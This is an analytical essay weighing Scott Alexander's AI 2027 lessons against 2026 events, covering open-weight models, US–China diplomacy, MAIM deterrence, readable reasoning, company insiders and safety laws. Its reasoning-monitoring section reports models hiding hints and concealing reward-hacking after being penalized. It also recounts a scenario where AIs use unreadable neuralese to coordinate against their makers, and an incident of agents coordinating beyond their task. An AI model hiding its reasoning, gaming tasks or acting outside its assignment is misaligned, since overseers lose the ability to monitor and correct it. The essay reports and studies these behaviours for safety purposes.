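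The four-month figure comes from the most recent measurement of hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model from just under seven months before, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so Alexander's "year or two" was probably too long even when he wrote it, at least for hacking.

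Other evidence suggests that the gap is small. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July, within a day of its launch, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular front-end coding ranking. Front-end coding is a narrow skill, however, and AISI warns that its figures do not show whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

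Measurements based on release dates also leave out unreleased models. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and unreleased models also found the cryptographic weaknesses. A government review before release adds to the delay. The lag behind the leading companies' internal models is therefore longer than four to seven months, but nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

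Even a 4-month lag could leave open models far behind during a fast takeoff. Four months before superintelligence in the scenario, AI has only just overtaken the best human AI researchers, and most of the progress is still to come. An open model at that level would be very useful but no match for a superintelligence. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds even if the lag is much shorter than he assumed, as long as takeoff takes about a year. If takeoff lasts four years, a model four months behind is eleven twelfths of the way through it when the leaders finish, and his conclusion is much weaker.

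The assumption of a constant lag is optimistic for open models in a fast takeoff. To stay four months behind, their developers would have to match the leaders' speedup, which would require comparable AI researchers and enough chips to run them. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a July statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, and Alexander expects companies to release few new models during takeoff, so the lag would grow then.

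### The fight over restricting them

The prediction that governments would restrict open models has been only partly right so far. The toughest American restrictions in 2026 fell on closed models, because those were the best at hacking and the government could tell their owners what to do. Alexander also thought developers would have to guarantee that nobody would use their models for hacking. Developers can't guarantee this, but they released the two Chinese models anyway. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of those models, and anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

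Pressure to restrict open models is growing, though, and by July some US officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese ones. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure, and that rules penalizing them would hand leadership in open models to other countries. The secret federal framework may already put them at a disadvantage. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

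Amodei also opposes a ban, arguing that it would restrict legitimate American businesses but do nothing to stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, an attacker could use AI to turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute.

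China may restrict its open models before the United States does. In July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. But shortly before, the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. One option was to ban public release altogether. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. Since the strongest open models are Chinese, strict controls could lengthen the lag considerably, whatever Washington decides.

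Alexander's lesson still allows open models to be very useful before superintelligence arrives, and their supporters' best argument is about that period. In June the US government showed that it could take a closed model away from its users almost overnight. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. Open models would limit the damage, because the excluded party could still run a model a few months older, and no government or company could switch it off.

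Open models also help defenders. A hospital or volunteer software project that cannot get into a program like Glasswing can run one privately and cheaply. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether restricting access to one company's model controls the capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily.

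Attackers can use open models at the same low price, and nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. AISI therefore treats the four to seven months by which open models lag closed ones as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before similar abilities spread without safeguards. That is not long to repair software that has gone unfixed for decades.

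## The US–China race, readable AI reasoning and company insiders

Alexander doesn't expect open models to restrain the first company that reaches superintelligence. A rival government might try to, and he bases his lesson about this on reasoning from the early nuclear age.

### A rival with three months left

If America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. If Russia learns a year in advance that America is about to get them, it can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American program. The country that gets the bomb first also has a reason to act quickly, because its advantage ends when the other side catches up. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947 for this reason.

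Alexander thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same way, and perhaps easier to use, since it might cause a bloodless regime change. If China learned that America would reach it three months earlier, China could submit, take drastic action such as bombing American data centers, or seek a deal.

The argument works only if both sides see superintelligence coming, the advantage would be decisive, and an attack would have a good chance of working. Doubt about one of these makes the others matter more. Suppose China values today's balance of power at 100, submission at 0, and a failed attack followed by war at −100, and that a successful attack restores the balance. If China is certain that American superintelligence would be decisive, attacking is better than waiting once the chance of success exceeds 50%. If China thinks the chance that it would be decisive is only 50%, waiting is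 worth 50, and the attack needs a chance of success above 75%. If China puts that chance at 20%, the attack needs a chance of success above 90%. War with a nuclear power could also be much worse than −100.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than Alexander suggests. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Soviets built their own bomb, with help from spies, rather than surrender or attack the American program. A country behind in AI can also try to catch up with help from spies, as China does in the scenario when it steals Agent-2.

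The danger remains even if the analogy fails. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, a prospect that could tempt rivals to strike first. They add that the spread of AI technology could preserve the balance, and AI could make relations more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers.

### What China has seen so far

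Chinese officials have noticed America's lead in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. According to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, the founder of the Chinese security company 360 went further and called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. He proposed that China build its own version, which would also benefit companies like his.

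None of this shows that Beijing expects superintelligence to settle the contest. The first risk on Chen's list was AI's threat to China's political and ideological security, including through easily made rumors. As Nardo points out, China has also not merged its AI companies into a national effort, as it does in the scenario. A government that thought it had a few years to avoid subjugation would probably not leave those companies to compete for scarce chips.

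Chips are China's main weakness. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in saying so, but independent estimates also show a large gap. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

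In November the United States tightened its chip restrictions again, including on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. These controls probably lengthen America's lead, but they also make it easier for China to see that it is losing. Alexander argues that this is when a country starts to consider desperate measures.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A month before Alexander's post, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. Since every state knows this, none expects to gain from a reckless race. To keep the threat from causing a war,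 Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the escalation steps clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities.

In Alexander's version, the losing side attacks because it is running out of time. Under MAIM, rivals would intervene much earlier and with much less force, so they would need to know when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the proposal's main warning sign, AI taking over AI research, may be hard for outsiders to detect and may leave too little time to respond. He favors limits that apply earlier and are easier to observe.

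A fast takeoff makes this objection much stronger. If the whole process takes a year and happens inside one company, a rival could take months to realize that it has begun.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The best outcome Alexander could imagine was a deal, perhaps for a peaceful international AI project. The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI when President Trump visited China in May 2026, which promised to end a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent said the aim was to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported.

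Before President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Even so, the two countries agreed during the visit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports. Its purpose is to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

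Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they both favored "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

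That agreement does not address the problem Alexander describes, because both countries could have a human approve every military operation and still race to superintelligence as fast as they can. The warning channel is more relevant because it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

Few experts want the current talks to go much further. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of anything like arms control, leaving export controls out of the talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants maximum pressure through export controls.

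### Alexander's odds of a pause, and Plan A

Alexander is more hopeful about a bigger deal, though not under this administration. In June 2026 he gave a 15% chance that, if Washington immediately sought a pause, talks would produce one designed well enough to satisfy both countries and most of the AI safety community. As reasons China might agree, *My AI Opinions* notes that its leaders have voiced concern about AI's risks and that a country behind in the race gains from any delay. China's reputation as a difficult negotiating partner and the possibility that the Trump administration would mishandle the talks count against a deal.

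He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to such a pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. This estimate is higher because that deadline allows time for a frightening accident, a gradual change in public opinion or a different president.

Alexander mostly uses "pause" to mean a slowdown. Each country would monitor the other's data centers and limit training to an agreed rate, which would give researchers time to test each generation of AI. He thinks a complete stop would eventually fail, because better algorithms would let small groups outside American and Chinese control race ahead. He estimates that a good agreement could gain 20 to 50 years, but he gives a 30-year pause a 5% chance of ending in disaster from each of three causes: bioweapons, nuclear war and social decline.

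Alexander's former co-authors have worked out a plan of this kind in much more detail. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can check what companies are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which is close to MAIM but part of an agreement.

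Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". The happier ending of *AI 2027* depends on the leading company slowing down for a few months, but they no longer expect the leader to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself.

In a comment on the announcement, the reader Tóth Csaba objected that the plan assumes politicians will come to see AI as the safety community does. He also asked why a government that did see it that way would leave the companies in private hands. The 2026 talks give his first point some support, since the two governments have agreed to discuss AI's risks but have not agreed to do anything that would delay superintelligence.

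### Reasoning that people can read

International monitoring can show how much computing a company is doing, but not what its AIs are planning. Alexander relies on the AIs continuing to reason in English to make their plans visible.

An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers through many layers of calculation. The results from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a long train of thought has to go through text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information ($\log_2 100{,}000$). A list of several thousand internal numbers can hold over a thousand times as much. A model using neuralese feeds those numbers back into itself, or sends them to another AI, without first reducing them to a token.

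This could make AIs faster and better at complex reasoning, and Alexander compares the messages between them to telepathy. But researchers could no longer read an AI's thoughts for signs of scheming or check what AIs were telling one another.

The choice between neuralese and English separates the scenario's two endings. In the one where humanity dies, the AIs think and communicate in neuralese. In the other, the company accepts weaker performance to keep them using English, which older models too simple to plot, such as GPT-4, could read. The AIs never manage to coordinate against their makers, and they invent better safety methods while people still control them. The one exception Alexander allows is that monitoring might work again if a simple model could translate neuralese reliably.

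Readable reasoning is less reliable than this contrast suggests, because a model may leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

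Training can also make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A company could therefore lose much of the benefit of having its models reason in English, even if it doesn't adopt neuralese.

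Developers took the issue seriously in 2025. In July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, Kokotajlo among them, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It describes readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity and urges companies to measure it, publish the results and consider them when choosing new designs. These recommendations did not bind any company. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that the reasoning of most leading models was still fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning was generally easier.

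The scenario's switch to neuralese happens in March 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction. Companies reveal little about how their newest models work, so outsiders might not learn of a switch for some time. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that recent generations of AI had become harder to oversee. They also describe an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated and acted outside their assigned task. Companies therefore have to monitor what AIs communicate to each other as well as each AI's private reasoning.

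### Ten people on the inside

A decision about neuralese during a fast takeoff would fall to a few people at one company. Alexander calls this lesson "Ten people on the inside", after a 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagined a company that is rushing and has little interest in the danger, where about ten employees try to make AI safer with few resources and little power to slow anyone down.

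Alexander's version includes more people. The company's leaders decide how much safety matters, the alignment team has to be good enough to find the problems, and ordinary employees can complain or revolt if their company behaves irresponsibly. In 2026 he estimated that a really good alignment team, with plenty of compute and years to work, would make catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team that the company rushes.

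This is why he opposed campaigns to get safety-minded people to quit AI companies. If a company will fill a job anyway, it is better for the job to go to someone who worries about the risks. He made an exception for geniuses who would greatly speed up AI progress.

One argument for leaving is that even ordinary employees help speed up the race. People inside may also come to share their company's views, or keep quiet to protect their jobs and stock. Any influence they have may also be short-lived. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over research, people could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. A threat to quit would also put less pressure on a company that no longer needed its staff.

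Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 showed how much attention a departure can get. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the initial training that makes models capable. He left two months before his stock vested and gave it up, according to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay hostile to the AI safety movement. Coxon wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got over a hundred million views within a day, and more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done.

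Leaving makes the most sense for an employee like Coxon, because his work made AI more capable and he could warn the public credibly only once. An alignment researcher gives up more by leaving, and at least at Anthropic, one can stay and still speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, stayed and publicly backed Coxon within hours, putting the risk above one in ten within a decade.

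Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, has used the argument about replacement to justify building AI faster. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Liu says that if he slacked off, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career. The argument can excuse almost any job at an AI company, so Alexander's advice makes sense only for people who would use the position to make AI safer.

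### Laws and safety cases

Alexander expected takeoff to be too fast for legislation, but some states passed laws before it began. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, nine months after his post. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, and it gives companies 72 hours to report critical incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but in the AI 2027 scenario superintelligence arrives before the first audit.

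These laws give outsiders more information but little power to stop a company. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. Chan and colleagues also find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies, where a takeoff would start, or do not specify what to report. Alexander was too pessimistic about whether laws could be passed in time, but he may still be right about who would make the important decisions.

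Alexander also underestimated the executive branch. He doubted that the national security state would object to a company's actions, but the US government restricted two Anthropic models less than ten weeks after the company revealed how well one of them could hack. Frightened officials can act much faster than Congress, though hacking frightens them more readily than an AI with the wrong goals does.

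To get more people involved, Alexander proposed that companies publish their safety cases, either voluntarily or because the law required it. A safety case argues that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, so it gives critics more specific claims to check than a framework, which describes how a company plans to handle risks in general. He thought publication would increase the number of people examining a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

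OpenAI has adopted part of the idea. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters most for Alexander's argument, because in a fast takeoff the dangerous models might never reach the public. It is unclear whether OpenAI will publish the safety cases. If it keeps them private, they may make its own decisions more careful, but the hundreds of outside readers Alexander wanted will not see them.
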